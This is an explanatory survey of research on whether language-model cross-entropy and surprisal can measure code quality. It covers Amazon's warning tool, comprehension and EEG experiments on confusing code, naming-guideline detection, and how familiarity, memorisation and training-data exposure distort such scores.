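Whether a project accepts a contribution is a measure closer to expert opinion, since experienced developers make the decision. In *Will they like this?*, Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015) used language models to measure how closely contributions to open-source projects resembled the existing code. Rejected contributions were significantly less similar than accepted ones, and less similar contributions were more likely to be reviewed thoroughly. More experienced contributors also conformed more closely to the project's style. These findings fit the idea that reviewers care about convention.

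The link between unusual style and rejection could also have other explanations. Newcomers may write less conventional code and also propose features that nobody wants, in which case the style did not cause the rejection. A contribution that adds something new needs names and calls that the project has never used, so it will score as dissimilar however well the developer wrote it. Reviewers also judge whether the project needs a change, which none of the five statements in the Schnappinger ratings covers. Dillmann and colleagues later compared cross-entropy with those ratings, and class size made a large difference to the result.

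### Amazon's four warnings

In *Neural Language Models for Code Quality Identification* (2022), Sengamedu and Zhao built a tool on this view at Amazon and asked developers what they thought of its warnings. They start from the problem that telling a developer that code has high cross-entropy does not help, because the developer still doesn't know what is wrong or how to improve it. Their tool therefore turns a model's probabilities into four specific warnings.

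They took the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on 2.7 million Java files from 19,300 public GitHub projects. Each project had at least ten stars, a rough filter for quality. They trained one version, the full model, on the code as written, and another, the skeletal model, on code with every name and literal value replaced by a placeholder, which left only the structure. In a test on 150,000 methods from other projects, the median cross-entropy was 2.15 bits with the full model and 0.67 with the skeletal one, so most of the unpredictability in code comes from names and values.

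The table gives the condition for each warning, along with the verdicts of the developers who reviewed the warnings.

| Warning | Condition | Useful | Not useful | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token error | Probability of the written token below 0.00001, and of another token above 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Unnatural code | Cross-entropy of the method above 2 bits | 34 | 22 | 20 |
| Repetitive code | Cross-entropy of the method below 0.3 bits | 34 | 23 | 6 |
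| Long and complex code | Total surprisal of the method above 500 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| All | | 95 | 48 | 34 |

The token-error warning uses the full model because the warning depends on exact names. In one project, the model gave a piece of the misspelled method name `getTaks` a probability of about 0.000004, and gave the correct spelling, `getTasks`, a probability of 0.998. A dictionary would not be enough to catch such errors because names in code are often not words.

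The warning for unnatural code relies mainly on the skeletal model, because unusual names would otherwise hide unusual structure. The warning flagged a return statement that mixed bit operations, a comparison and a method call, as well as smaller things, such as a stray space after a minus sign. The repetitive-code warning uses the skeletal model too.

The warning for long and complex code adds up the surprisals without dividing by the number of tokens. This total equals cross-entropy multiplied by length, so the warning depends strongly on length. With base-2 logarithms, a method's total would pass 500 at about 230 tokens if it had the full model's median score, and at about 750 tokens if it had the skeletal model's.

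Sengamedu and Zhao chose the thresholds by inspecting 500 warnings. The thresholds seem rough, since some of the paper's own examples don't meet them. The suggestion to rename `urll` to `urls` concerned a token with a probability of about 0.00007, and their example of swapped operands, a method with the condition `null != connections`, had a cross-entropy of 1.89 bits.

To reduce false alarms, they also trained a copy of the model on the project under review. The general model gave one short method 2.25 bits, partly because it lacked the usual keyword that sets which other code may call it. Other methods in the same file also left the keyword out, and the project's own model gave the method 1.61 bits, below the threshold. This matches Hindle and colleagues' finding that projects have their own regularities, and it means that a method can be conventional within its project even if it is unnatural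 by general standards.

Sengamedu and Zhao drew another 500 warnings for the evaluation, and 11 experienced developers gave verdicts on 177 of them. The developers called 95 useful, which is 54 percent of all 177 and 66.4 percent of the 143 that remain after leaving out the "not sure" answers. Sengamedu and Zhao describe the false positive rate as low, which seems generous when a third of the clear verdicts were negative. But some of the "not useful" verdicts came from developers who agreed there was a problem but saw no good way to fix it.

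The warning for unnatural code comes closest to using cross-entropy as a measure of quality, and developers found it less convincing than the warnings for token errors or long code. They called only 34 of its 76 warnings useful and were unsure about 20, which Sengamedu and Zhao attribute to the judgement being subjective. Excluding the unsure cases, developers found 61 percent useful, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Token-error warnings did much better, though on only 11 cases. They require both a surprising token and the model to assign very high probability to a specific alternative, which the developer can check at a glance. The warning for long and complex code also did well, but a simple line count might have earned similar approval.

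The developers saw only code that the tool had flagged, so we do not know how often they would have found something to improve in ordinary methods. They also rated the usefulness of the recommendations rather than the quality of the code. The study therefore supports using extreme cross-entropy values to select code for review, but it does not show whether a method with 0.6 bits is better than one with 0.9.

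### Code that is too predictable

Sengamedu and Zhao found that the methods with the lowest cross-entropy usually repeat the same structure many times, which makes them tedious to maintain and prone to copying errors. This contradicts the simplest form of the view, under which these methods should be the best. Developers often agreed with the repetitive-code warning, finding it useful in 34 of 57 clear verdicts, almost the same share as for the unnatural-code warning.

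This happens because a language model scores each piece of code given the code before it. Once a pattern has appeared a few times, another copy is the most likely continuation, since code that has repeated a pattern usually repeats it again. The model therefore gives a tenth copy a high probability, even though good programmers would have moved the pattern into a loop or a separate method long before then.

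Suppose a block of 30 tokens has an average surprisal of 0.7 bits per token, close to the skeletal model's median, and each repeat of the block averages 0.1 bits per token. The cross-entropy of k copies, including the first, is (0.7 + 0.1 × (k − 1)) / k bits per token.

| Copies of the block | Tokens | Cross-entropy in bits | Total surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.70 | 21 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.40 | 24 |
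| 4 | 120 | 0.25 | 30 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.16 | 48 |

Pasting the block three more times lowers an ordinary method's cross-entropy below the warning threshold of 0.3 bits. If lower cross-entropy were taken to mean better code, the method would seem to improve with each copy. Total surprisal rises slowly with each copy, so it would not penalise the repetition much either.

One of the paper's examples is a method that converts a text identifier into 16 bytes with 16 nearly identical lines, each reading two characters. It scores 0.22 bits, and Sengamedu and Zhao recommend a loop. But the positions skip a character in four places, where such identifiers have hyphens, so a loop would need extra logic and might not be much clearer. A careful reader would also check those positions for mistakes, and the skeletal model cannot detect an error there because it replaces all numbers with the same placeholder.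 The full model keeps the actual names and values, but Ray and colleagues' `maxChunkSize` bug had a low score even though their model kept the names. A mistake that is common in the training code could also score low.

If both extremes are bad, a rank correlation between cross-entropy and expert ratings will understate whatever relationship exists, because Spearman's rho measures only how consistently one rises or falls with the other. How much this matters depends on how many methods lie at the extremes. In Sengamedu and Zhao's test, a quarter of the methods scored below 0.54 bits with the skeletal model and 5 percent scored above 1.51, so smaller shares fall below 0.3 and above 2. Repetitive methods would weaken the correlation only slightly in a collection of ordinary code, but could weaken it much more in a collection with many of them, such as one full of long classes that build a user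 interface line by line.

Supporters of the view could respond by measuring how far a score lies from the usual value, in either direction. Ray and colleagues already compared each line with others of its type, though they treated only high values as suspicious. A two-sided measure would reward ordinary code rather than the most predictable code. This still fits the argument about convention, since developers conventionally avoid repeating themselves. But someone would have to find the best value separately for each model. Average scores for the same code vary so much between models that the thresholds of 0.3 and 2 bits apply only to the tool for which Sengamedu and Zhao chose them.

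## The view that surprise is useful only locally

High surprisal may show where a reader is likely to have trouble, and a difference in surprisal may show which of two versions of the same code is easier to follow. People who take this view do not expect the average surprisal of a whole program to measure its quality.

Part of the reason is that cross-entropy averages surprisal over all tokens, so a single confusing expression affects it less in longer code. Suppose the expression adds 9 bits of surprisal. That raises the cross-entropy of a 50-token snippet by 0.18 bits per token, but that of a 3,000-token class by only 0.003. Cross-entropy differs by far more than that between ordinary pieces of code, as it did between the methods in Sengamedu and Zhao's test.

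Comparing two versions of the same code largely avoids this problem. The versions have the same purpose and mostly the same names, so most of the surprisal cancels out, and the remaining difference comes from how the programmer wrote the code.

### Two versions of the same line

Programmers in the 2019 survey by Casalnuovo's group tended to prefer the less surprising of two equivalent lines. Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan, in *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?* (2020), tested whether people also understand such lines better. They trained a small language model on 21 popular Java projects and took 64 lines from nine others. As in the survey, they rewrote each line without changing its meaning, either by swapping the two sides of an operation or by adding or removing unnecessary parentheses. Half of the rewrites raised the surprisal and half lowered it, and the researchers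 favoured pairs with a large difference.

The analysis covers 111 people recruited online, who reported an average of 10.5 years of Java experience. Each saw one version of 32 of the lines, with values for the variables, and worked out the result mentally. Some answers were numbers, such as how many times a loop would run, and others were true or false.

People who answered correctly took about 21.8 seconds with the less surprising version and 23.3 seconds with the more surprising one, a difference of 7 percent (95 percent interval about 2 to 13 percent). The difference was about 15 percent when people had to type a number, but it was not statistically significant for true-or-false questions, which are easier to guess.

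The effect on accuracy is uncertain because the interval around the original estimate includes zero, although Abdelsalam and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing that surprising code lowers accuracy. If 80 percent of people answered correctly about the less surprising version, the estimate implies that about 76 percent would answer correctly about the more surprising one, with an interval from 70 to 82 percent.

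Results varied widely between individual pairs. Changing `time -= hours * 60 * 60` to `time -= 60 * hours * 60` raised the surprisal and added 22.5 seconds to the median time. But removing the first pair of parentheses from `(2.0 / sampleSize) * (prediction - lb)` lowered the surprisal, and the share of correct answers fell from 93 to 57 percent. Adding parentheses to the stopping condition of an unusual loop raised the surprisal and cut the median time by 26.1 seconds.

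These are the most extreme of the 64 pairs, with only about 28 people per version, so chance probably exaggerates them. Still, both exceptions involve parentheses to which the language model gave a low probability. Unnecessary parentheses can help readers who are unsure about the order of operations, even if most programmers leave them out.

### Atoms of confusion and brain recordings

Atoms of confusion are small, valid code patterns that have misled readers in experiments. The table shows four of them with clean versions that do the same thing.

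| Atom | Confusing version | Clean version |
|---|---|---|
| Increment inside an expression | `int R = 3 + V1++;` | `int R = 3 + V1; V1++;` |
| Operator precedence | `2 - 4 / 2` | `2 - (4 / 2)` |
| Omitted braces | `for (...) R++; R++;` | `for (...) { R++; } R++;` |
| Number format | `12 & 3` | `0b1100 & 0b0011` |

In the first example, `V1++` adds one to `V1` only after the program has used the old value. If `V1` is 2, `R` becomes 5, but a reader who adds the one too early gets 6. The clean version makes this mistake much less likely.

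Bergum, Maurer and colleagues (2024), in *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity*, studied how the brain responds to such patterns. Twenty-four programmers each read 72 short Java snippets and reported the final value of a variable. Every snippet had a confusing and a clean version, and each participant saw only one of the two. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked, and scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). Participants took between three and four seconds on average to reach the crucial expression, but the time varied a great deal, so the researchers aligned the recordings to the moment each person first looked at it.

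About 0.4 to 0.7 seconds after that first look, the voltage at the front of the scalp was more positive for confusing code than for clean code. Language researchers call this response the late frontal positivity and see it when a word is unexpected but still makes sense. For example, a reader told that a man bought a woman a pearl necklace "for her collection" probably expected "for her birthday". Words that make no sense in their context, or that break the grammar, usually produce different responses. Surprisal is a plausible match for the late frontal positivity because it is also high when a valid token appears where another was much more likely.

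Abdelsalam and colleagues compared these recordings with the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight code model from Alibaba. They calculated the perplexity of every token in both versions of the 72 snippets. They then took the average and the highest value over each whole snippet and over a marked region containing only the atom or its clean counterpart. These regions were typically two or three tokens long.

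All four measures were significantly higher for the confusing versions. The table gives the effect sizes, where 0 means no consistent difference and, by a common convention, 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 a large one.

| Perplexity measure | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Average over the whole snippet | 0.25 |
| Highest value in the whole snippet | 0.39 |
| Average over the marked region | 0.42 |
| Highest value in the marked region | 0.45 |

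The figure of 0.39 probably overstates the effect for the highest value in the whole snippet. The published test statistics match a test on only 26 pairs, which suggests that the highest value was the same in both versions of the other 46. Over all 72 pairs, the effect size would be about 0.24. In the paper's example, a decrement inside an expression raised the region's average perplexity from 1 to 9 and its highest value from 1 to 555. The snippet's average rose only from 20 to 26, and its highest value stayed at 2,661 because the most surprising token was outside the region. These snippets were only a few lines long, and the researchers expect whole-snippet measures to work less well as code gets longer.

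Next, they compared the highest perplexity in each region with the strength of the late frontal positivity, averaged over the people who had read that version. The rank correlation was 0.47 for the confusing versions and 0.05, far from statistically significant, for the clean ones. Five smaller models gave very similar results.

The correlation for clean code matters more for grading ordinary programs, because most of their expressions are not atoms of confusion. With 72 regions, the data would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.28. Each average used at most 12 recordings, so noise could also hide a weak correlation, although it did not hide the correlation for confusing code.

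### Finding confusing places automatically

Abdelsalam and colleagues also built a detector that needs no information about where the atoms are. It selects tokens whose perplexity stands out from that of their neighbours, expands each one into a meaningful unit such as an operator with its variable, and merges units that overlap. It then discards names, types, punctuation and whole control structures. Names near the start of a snippet, for example, often have high perplexity only because the model has little context to predict them from.

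The detector found 46 of the 72 atoms, or 64 percent, but it also flagged 27 of the 72 clean counterparts, or 38 percent. It flagged 115 regions in the confusing snippets and 112 in the clean ones, so the number of warnings would barely help anyone tell the two versions apart. Abdelsalam and colleagues point out that some warnings about clean snippets may be justified, because a clean version is only meant to be less confusing than its counterpart. Many readers would still have to think about `0b1100 & 0b0011`, for example.

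False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary code, because the researchers planted an atom in half of the experiment's snippets. If 1 in 20 comparable expressions in a real project were confusing, only about 8 percent of the warnings about comparable expressions would be correct at the detector's rates. The researchers also tuned the detector on the snippets they tested it on, so it might miss more atoms in new code.

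Saarland University's press release *Humans and large language models respond surprisingly similarly to confusing program code* (2025) says the detector discovered more than 150 new patterns that coincided with increased brain activity. The paper supports a weaker claim. The detector flagged 154 regions that overlapped with neither an atom nor a clean counterpart. Within these regions, perplexity correlated with the brain response at 0.36 in confusing snippets and 0.24 in clean ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

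Even a reliable detector of confusion might not predict what experts say about code. In the experiment by Bergum and colleagues, participants answered correctly for 88 percent of the clean snippets and 70 percent of the confusing ones. Yet they rated the task as easy almost as often for confusing snippets (82 percent) as for clean ones (86 percent). Many apparently did not notice that they had misread the code. If experts overlook the same patterns, a score that detected all of them could still correlate only weakly with expert ratings. Abdelsalam and colleagues also cite a survey in which most programmers recognised certain patterns as confusing but were often reluctant to rewrite code that worked.

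### Whether a change looks natural

Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) come closer to measuring opinion in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, because they asked developers about readability. They were studying tools that repair bugs automatically. Researchers often test such tools by rewriting buggy programs without changing their behaviour, but some rewrites don't look like code a programmer would write. For example, one renamed the variable `val1` to `b5saeqw1`.

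Le-Cong and colleagues interviewed four senior developers and used their answers to define a change as unnatural if it makes the code less readable or breaks its conventions. Ten other developers, with one to seven years of experience, then judged 1,098 changes to Java methods. Five of them rated each change on two four-point scales, one for readability and one for conventions. At least four of the five considered 641 changes natural and 214 unnatural. They were more divided over the other 243, and overall agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for several raters) of 0.32.

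The researchers then tested whether cross-entropy could separate natural changes from unnatural ones. They first used the cross-entropy of the changed method on its own, and then the relative change from the original:

relative change = (H after − H before) / H before

Suppose one rewrite raises a method's cross-entropy from 1.0 to 1.2 bits, and another raises a different method's from 2.0 to 2.1 bits. The second method's cross-entropy is still higher, but it rose by only 5 percent, compared with 20 percent for the first.

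The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen unnatural change scores higher than a randomly chosen natural one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Language model | Raw cross-entropy after the change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Model based on four-token sequences | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| BLOOM | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Code Llama | 0.40 | 0.70 |

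Raw cross-entropy did worse than guessing with every model. A method's cross-entropy before and after a change had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 0.99, so the raw value depended mostly on the method rather than the change. The AUC fell as low as 0.40, so the methods that received unnatural changes must also have been more predictable to begin with.

Subtracting the original value removes most of this difference between methods, and the absolute change in cross-entropy reached an AUC of 0.54 to 0.63. Dividing that change by the original value raised the AUC to between 0.55 and 0.70, perhaps because an added bit stands out more in code that is otherwise easy to predict. An AUC of 0.70 is still modest, since the score would misorder about three in ten pairs.

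Among the changes that had divided the developers, the relative change did not distinguish natural ones from unnatural ones. But a majority considered only 16 of these changes natural, compared with 227 unnatural, and 16 cases are too few for a good comparison.

The relative change is useful only when there is an earlier version to compare with. A code reviewer usually has one, but an expert rating an unfamiliar class does not. Unlike these rewrites, real edits often change what the code does, and new behaviour can raise cross-entropy without making the code worse.

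### Names that break naming guidelines

Another option is to compare the code with what the language model would have predicted in its place. Villmow, Campos and colleagues, in *How Well Can Masked Language Models Spot Identifiers That Violate Naming Guidelines?* (2023), did this for the names of variables, methods and other program elements. They used 28 published guidelines as their reference, such as using dictionary words, giving collections plural names and starting method names with a verb.

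Six developers checked 2,143 names in 59 Java files from popular projects and found that 677 of them, or 32 percent, broke at least one guideline. They also wrote better or worse alternatives for a sample of names. The researchers used these to create 30 variations of each file, replacing up to five good names with bad ones in each. The test therefore relied on planted faults, as the experiment on atoms of confusion did.

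CodeDoctor is a model trained to recover hidden names from the code before and after them. The first score for a name was its perplexity. But a name can be hard to predict either because it is bad or because the surrounding code doesn't indicate what it should be. The second score therefore compared the likelihood of the actual name with that of the alternative the model rated most likely.

Suppose two names in a program each have a surprisal of 6 bits. If the name the model rates most likely has a surprisal of 1 bit in the first case and 5 bits in the second, only the first name looks suspicious. Amazon's token-error warning uses much the same principle.

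Villmow and colleagues ranked the names in each file from most to least suspicious and scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 100 percent if every violation ranks above every acceptable name. Ranking by perplexity scored 55 percent, ranking by comparison with the model's most probable name scored 62 percent, and a random order scored 18 percent. InCoder, a larger model without CodeDoctor's training in recovering names, scored 25 percent. High surprisal may therefore be a much weaker sign of a bad name in an ordinary language model than in one trained to recover names.

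The results for individual guidelines ranged from 29 to 91 percent. The model did worse on guidelines that programmers often ignore, such as those against single-letter names and names that include the type. Villmow and colleagues explain that their method treats the code in the training data as good, so common bad habits look normal. The surrounding code can have the same effect, because in a file full of single-letter names, a model should assign a high probability to another one.

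Hiding all the names at once removes that influence but also removes useful clues. Perplexity then scored 53 percent. The comparison with the name the model rated most likely fell to 28 percent, because the model could no longer reliably suggest good alternatives.

### From single places to whole classes

It is easier to check whether a class follows the guidelines than to judge its overall quality, but a class can follow all of them and still be hard to maintain. An expert in the Schnappinger study might want to split up a class that combines several unrelated tasks, even if each line is clear. Such a class may contain no expression that makes a reader stumble and no token with unusually high surprisal.

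Conversely, a single `V1++` in the wrong place may cause a serious misunderstanding in a class that experts rightly consider well organised. They would probably want to know about the line but would have little reason to lower their rating of the whole class. Rong and colleagues also found no reliable link between perplexity and how well people understood whole methods.

Local measurements might still yield a better score for whole classes. The readability model by Wang and Barr uses surprisal only at selected places instead of averaging it over every token. Its features include the surprisal of the first piece of each name and of the values assigned to variables. For literal values, such as numbers and text strings, it averages surprisal over only the 20 percent that are hardest to predict. Several of these features use bits per byte of source text, so they depend less on how the language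 model splits the code into tokens. The model also includes features that do not use surprisal, so its overall agreement with human ratings does not show how much the surprisal features contribute.

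## The view that cross-entropy measures familiarity

A language model's main training adjusts it to predict the next token in a huge amount of code with lower cross-entropy, regardless of whether the code is good. On the sceptical view, cross-entropy therefore measures how closely a program resembles the training data, and it tracks quality only where common code is also good.

Suppose that at some point in a program, a share q of the training examples continue in one way and the rest in another. If the model gives the first continuation a probability of p, its average surprisal at that point is:

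−q × log₂ p − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − p)

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so training pushes them towards those frequencies. If 80 percent of programmers take a shortcut at some point in the code and 20 percent do the job properly, a model that matches these frequencies assigns the shortcut a surprisal of 0.32 bits and the proper version 2.32 bits, whatever the minority's reasons.

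Developers often train a model further, for example by rewarding code that passes tests, which can move the probabilities away from the raw frequencies. The studies of memorisation described below mostly used models without this extra training.

Copying also raises frequency. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) examined ten datasets used to train models and found that between 5 and 69 percent of the items were surplus near-copies of others. A file that appears ten times has ten times the weight in training, so one programmer's decision that nine others copied without thinking counts as much as ten separate decisions.

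### Bad code that is common

Code smells are signs of poor design, such as a method with too many parameters. In *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?*, Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) measured the probabilities that two models assigned to the tokens of smells in popular Python projects, using 100 examples of each of 13 kinds. The average token probability was above 0.5 for ten kinds. It was about 0.8 for code that catches every possible error instead of only the expected ones. Names containing characters outside the basic English set had the lowest average, at 0.20 to 0.24.

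These figures show that the models gave the smells high probabilities, but the study did not compare them with clean code, which might have had even higher ones. Velasco and colleagues suspect that the models learned the smells from public code, but they did not test this. The naming experiment by Villmow and colleagues is better evidence that cross-entropy measures familiarity, because their model was worse at detecting violations of the guidelines that programmers often ignore.

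Models also generate code smells readily. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) compared four models' solutions with human reference solutions to the same tasks and reports 42 to 85 percent more smells in the models' code.

Outdated interfaces are another case. In 2021, the maintainers of the machine learning library PyTorch deprecated the function `torch.lstsq`, advising programmers to use `torch.linalg.lstsq` instead and planning to remove the old function. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries, and about 28,000 functions from public projects that used either the old or the new call. They cut each function off just before the line with the call and added up the log-probabilities that six models gave to the tokens of each version.

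The call that a function had originally used, whether old or new, was significantly more probable than the alternative. New names are often longer, which lowers their total probability, but length alone cannot explain why the more probable call differed between the two groups of functions. The surprisal of a call therefore depends partly on whether it matches the age of the surrounding code. If a developer updates one call in an old file, the score may get worse even though a reviewer would welcome the change.

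A model has even less information about an interface change that happened after its training data ended. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tried to stop three models from generating deprecated calls. Calls that maintainers deprecated after a model's training data ended were much harder to remove than those deprecated earlier, perhaps because the training data contained them only as the normal way to do the job.

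Telling a model about an interface change helps only partly. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 models descriptions of 270 recent interface changes and asked for example programs. Among the programs that adopted the change, 43 percent ran successfully. This rose to 66 percent when the models also received the full documentation. These were older models, such as Code Llama and GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may do better. But a tool that scores a file usually gives the model no release notes.

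Boilerplate, the standard text that programmers copy from project to project, gets low scores for the same reason. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that the code that models recite from memory is largely web-page boilerplate, and *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) notes that models tend to have low perplexity on licence notices. A long licence notice would therefore lower, and so improve, a file's score, although experts in the Schnappinger study complained about such notices. Dillmann and colleagues removed comments, which takes out the licence notices but leaves boilerplate in the code itself.

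### Good code that is rare

In a program for a blood laboratory, `haematocrit` is a better name than `value`, but `value` is far more common in public code. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* addresses this problem with its "sympathetic uniqueness principle". Rare names often indicate unusual functionality, so a tool should keep an unusual name in an unusual context. The paper's tool, Naturalize, represents rare names with a shared placeholder so that it can recognise where a rare name is normal, an exception that plain cross-entropy doesn't make.

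The same paper describes a code review at Microsoft in which a reviewer objected that the parameter names `res` and `str` did not convey enough meaning, and the developer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. A model trained on all public code might well give `res` the higher probability, since so many programmers use it. Naturalize can learn instead from the team's own code, where the longer names fit the convention. Whether the model's score matches the reviewer's judgement therefore depends on whose code the model learned from.

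Necessary constants can also have high surprisal. Suppose a pump must shut down at a pressure of 4730 units, and nothing earlier in the file indicates that figure. If every digit is equally likely, each has a surprisal of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the whole number has a surprisal of 13.3 bits. The mistyped value 4370 would have the same surprisal. The digits of π have very low surprisal because they appear in so much code. For numbers like these, surprisal mostly reflects whether they appeared in the training data or earlier in the file.

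An uncommon but suitable algorithm also adds to the code's surprisal, though less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues show five completions of a function that checks whether an object is close enough to its goal. One uses a deprecated function, one uses its replacement, and the other three compare the positions in different ways. If five approaches are equally likely, choosing any one of them adds log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. An approach with a probability of 1 in 50 adds 5.6 bits.

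Most of the extra 5.6 bits come from the first few tokens, because the rest is easier to predict once the approach is clear. Averaged over a function of 200 tokens, they add only 0.03 bits per token. The sceptical argument is therefore weaker for a single unusual algorithm than for a file full of specialist names and constants.

### Averages and totals

Duplicated code lowers the average surprisal, which is why Sengamedu and Zhao's tool flags very low scores, but it raises the total surprisal. Suppose a function has 100 tokens at 1.5 bits each, or 150 bits, and a developer pastes in a copy that adds 0.2 bits per token, or 20 bits. The average falls to 0.85 bits per token while the total rises to 170 bits. The copy makes the code worse because anyone who fixes a mistake in one place must remember to fix it in the other.

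The average falls whenever the added code is more predictable than the existing code, whatever its quality. The total moves in the right direction in this example, but the table shows that it also rises when a useful check for invalid input is added. The figures in the table are based on assumed values of 8 tokens at 2 bits each for a second call to the function, and 30 tokens at 1.2 bits each for the check.

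| Version | Tokens | Total surprisal in bits | Average in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 100 | 150 | 1.50 |
| With a pasted copy | 200 | 170 | 0.85 |
| With a second call instead of a copy | 108 | 166 | 1.54 |
| With an input check | 130 | 186 | 1.43 |

The version with the pasted copy has the best average cross-entropy of the four. Its total is slightly worse than that of the version that calls the function again, which is the correct order. But the total also makes the input check look worse than the pasted copy, because every added token increases the total or leaves it unchanged. Totals are therefore useful mainly for comparing programs that do the same thing.

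Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, use totals in this way. Their system takes several programs with similar parts and generates different ways of moving the shared parts into a common library. Among the versions that pass at least as many tests as the original, it picks the one with the lowest total surprisal:

total = −log p(library) − Σ log p(program | library)

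The model reads the library before each program, so a call to a library function adds little surprisal, but the library's own surprisal also counts towards the total. The researchers did not simply seek the shortest code, because very short programs can be incomprehensible. On a set of programming-contest solutions, their method reduced the total surprisal by 47 percent and the number of tokens by 34 percent.

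Four judges also looked at 19 pairs of rewritten programs, all of which passed their tests, and chose the better version of each pair. The total agreed with their choices better than the number of tokens or cyclomatic complexity did, although the number of tokens also did reasonably well. The test was small and the judges had co-written the paper, but they did not know the scores and had been told not to prefer a version just because its main programs were short.

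### Memorisation and exposure

A model that has memorised a file gives it a very low cross-entropy. How likely this is depends on whether the file or a near copy was in the training data. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, used cross-entropy to look for memorisation. They compared the cross-entropy of files from Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs and their fixes, with that of files from Java projects published in 2024, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

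CodeGen-Multi, an older model, had a cross-entropy of only 0.15 nats (0.22 bits) on the Defects4J files and 5.63 times that on the new projects. When given the first part of one solution, the model continued it word for word, including the comments. Ramos and colleagues point out that the new projects may also differ in kind from the training data, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Defects4J also draws on prominent projects, whose code may be better than average.

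GitBug-Java is a newer collection of bugs than Defects4J, and fewer of its projects appear in a common training dataset. CodeGen-Multi's cross-entropy was 3.82 times as high on GitBug-Java as on Defects4J. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a newer model trained on far more data, the ratio was only 1.27. Both models were tested on the same two collections, so differences in the collections' quality cannot explain why the gap shrank so much.

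Familiarity could distort any test of cross-entropy against expert ratings. If a model's training data contained many copies of one project in the Schnappinger dataset and few of another, the model would assign lower cross-entropy to the first project's classes, even if experts rated both projects the same.

One possible correction is to compare two models. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* uses the ratio between a large model's perplexity and a small one's. Both models assign low perplexity to trivial repeated text, but the large model memorises more of everything else, so a file with unusually low perplexity under only the large model is more likely to have been memorised.

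### Bugs, fixes and the training data

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) studied bugs fixable by changing a single statement, such as a wrong operator or variable name. It used 16,899 of these bugs from open-source Java projects, each with its fix. The study gave several models the code before each faulty statement and compared their continuations with the buggy and fixed versions.

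The largest version of Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, reproduced the bug in 4,452 cases and the fix in 2,267. Other models reproduced the bug 1.3 to 2.1 times as often as the fix. Most continuations matched neither version. The test covered only places where a person had already made a mistake, so the results do not mean that the models wrote more bugs than correct code in general.

Codex's continuations had almost the same average surprisal whether they matched a bug or its fix, and a higher average when they matched neither. The bugs Codex reproduced had also lasted longer, a median of 265 code changes before they were fixed, compared with 106 for the bugs where it produced the fix. Jesse and colleagues could not check whether the bugs or the fixes were in Codex's training data, because OpenAI had not published it.

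In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) reused the 16,899 pairs with models whose training data they could check. They focused on StarCoder2-7B, which was trained on code from the public dataset The Stack v2. The dataset is 68 terabytes, so they searched it with a Bloom filter, a compact index that shows whether an item is probably in a collection.

The index stores one 50-character sequence for every 50 characters of each file, ignoring spaces and line breaks. A search string must therefore have at least 50 + 50 − 1 = 99 characters to guarantee that it contains a whole stored sequence. The researchers extended shorter statements to 99 characters with the code on either side. They counted a version as present in the training data if its match score was at least 90 percent. The index wrongly reports a match about 0.1 percent of the time.

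The method is less exact than that error rate suggests. When a statement is short, the matching 50 characters may cover only about half of it. If the bug and the fix differ in the other half, both versions will count as present even if only one appeared in training. The search can also miss a statement that appeared in training with different code around it.

For each pair, the researchers compared the perplexity of the faulty and corrected statements, given the same preceding code. They also compared the lowest probability the model gave to any token in each statement. The last two columns of the table show how often the corrected statement scored better on each measure with StarCoder2-7B.

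| Version in the training data | Number of pairs | Fix has lower perplexity | Fix has higher lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 62% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 44% | 78% |
| Both | 2,169 | 51% | 73% |
| Neither | 11,286 | 57% | 76% |

The comparison between the first two groups used 1,109 pairs from each, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the 18-point difference between them is far too large to be chance. Perplexity tended to be lower for the version that was in the training data. The average across all four groups, weighted by the number of pairs, is about 56 percent. Without the information on exposure, that average would have looked like a weak but general tendency to favour correct code.

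Exposure may not account for the whole 18 points, because the groups also differ in how long their bugs lasted. Bugs in the bug-only group lasted for an average of 14,152 code changes, compared with 4,735 in the group with neither version. A long-lived bug has more time to get into a training dataset, but it may also look more natural to begin with. Ray and colleagues, using a model trained on the same project, had already found that long-lived bugs have lower scores.

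The lowest token probability favoured the fix in every group, most often when only the bug had been in the training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that this measure captures something about correctness that exposure during training does not distort. It depends only on the most surprising token in the statement.

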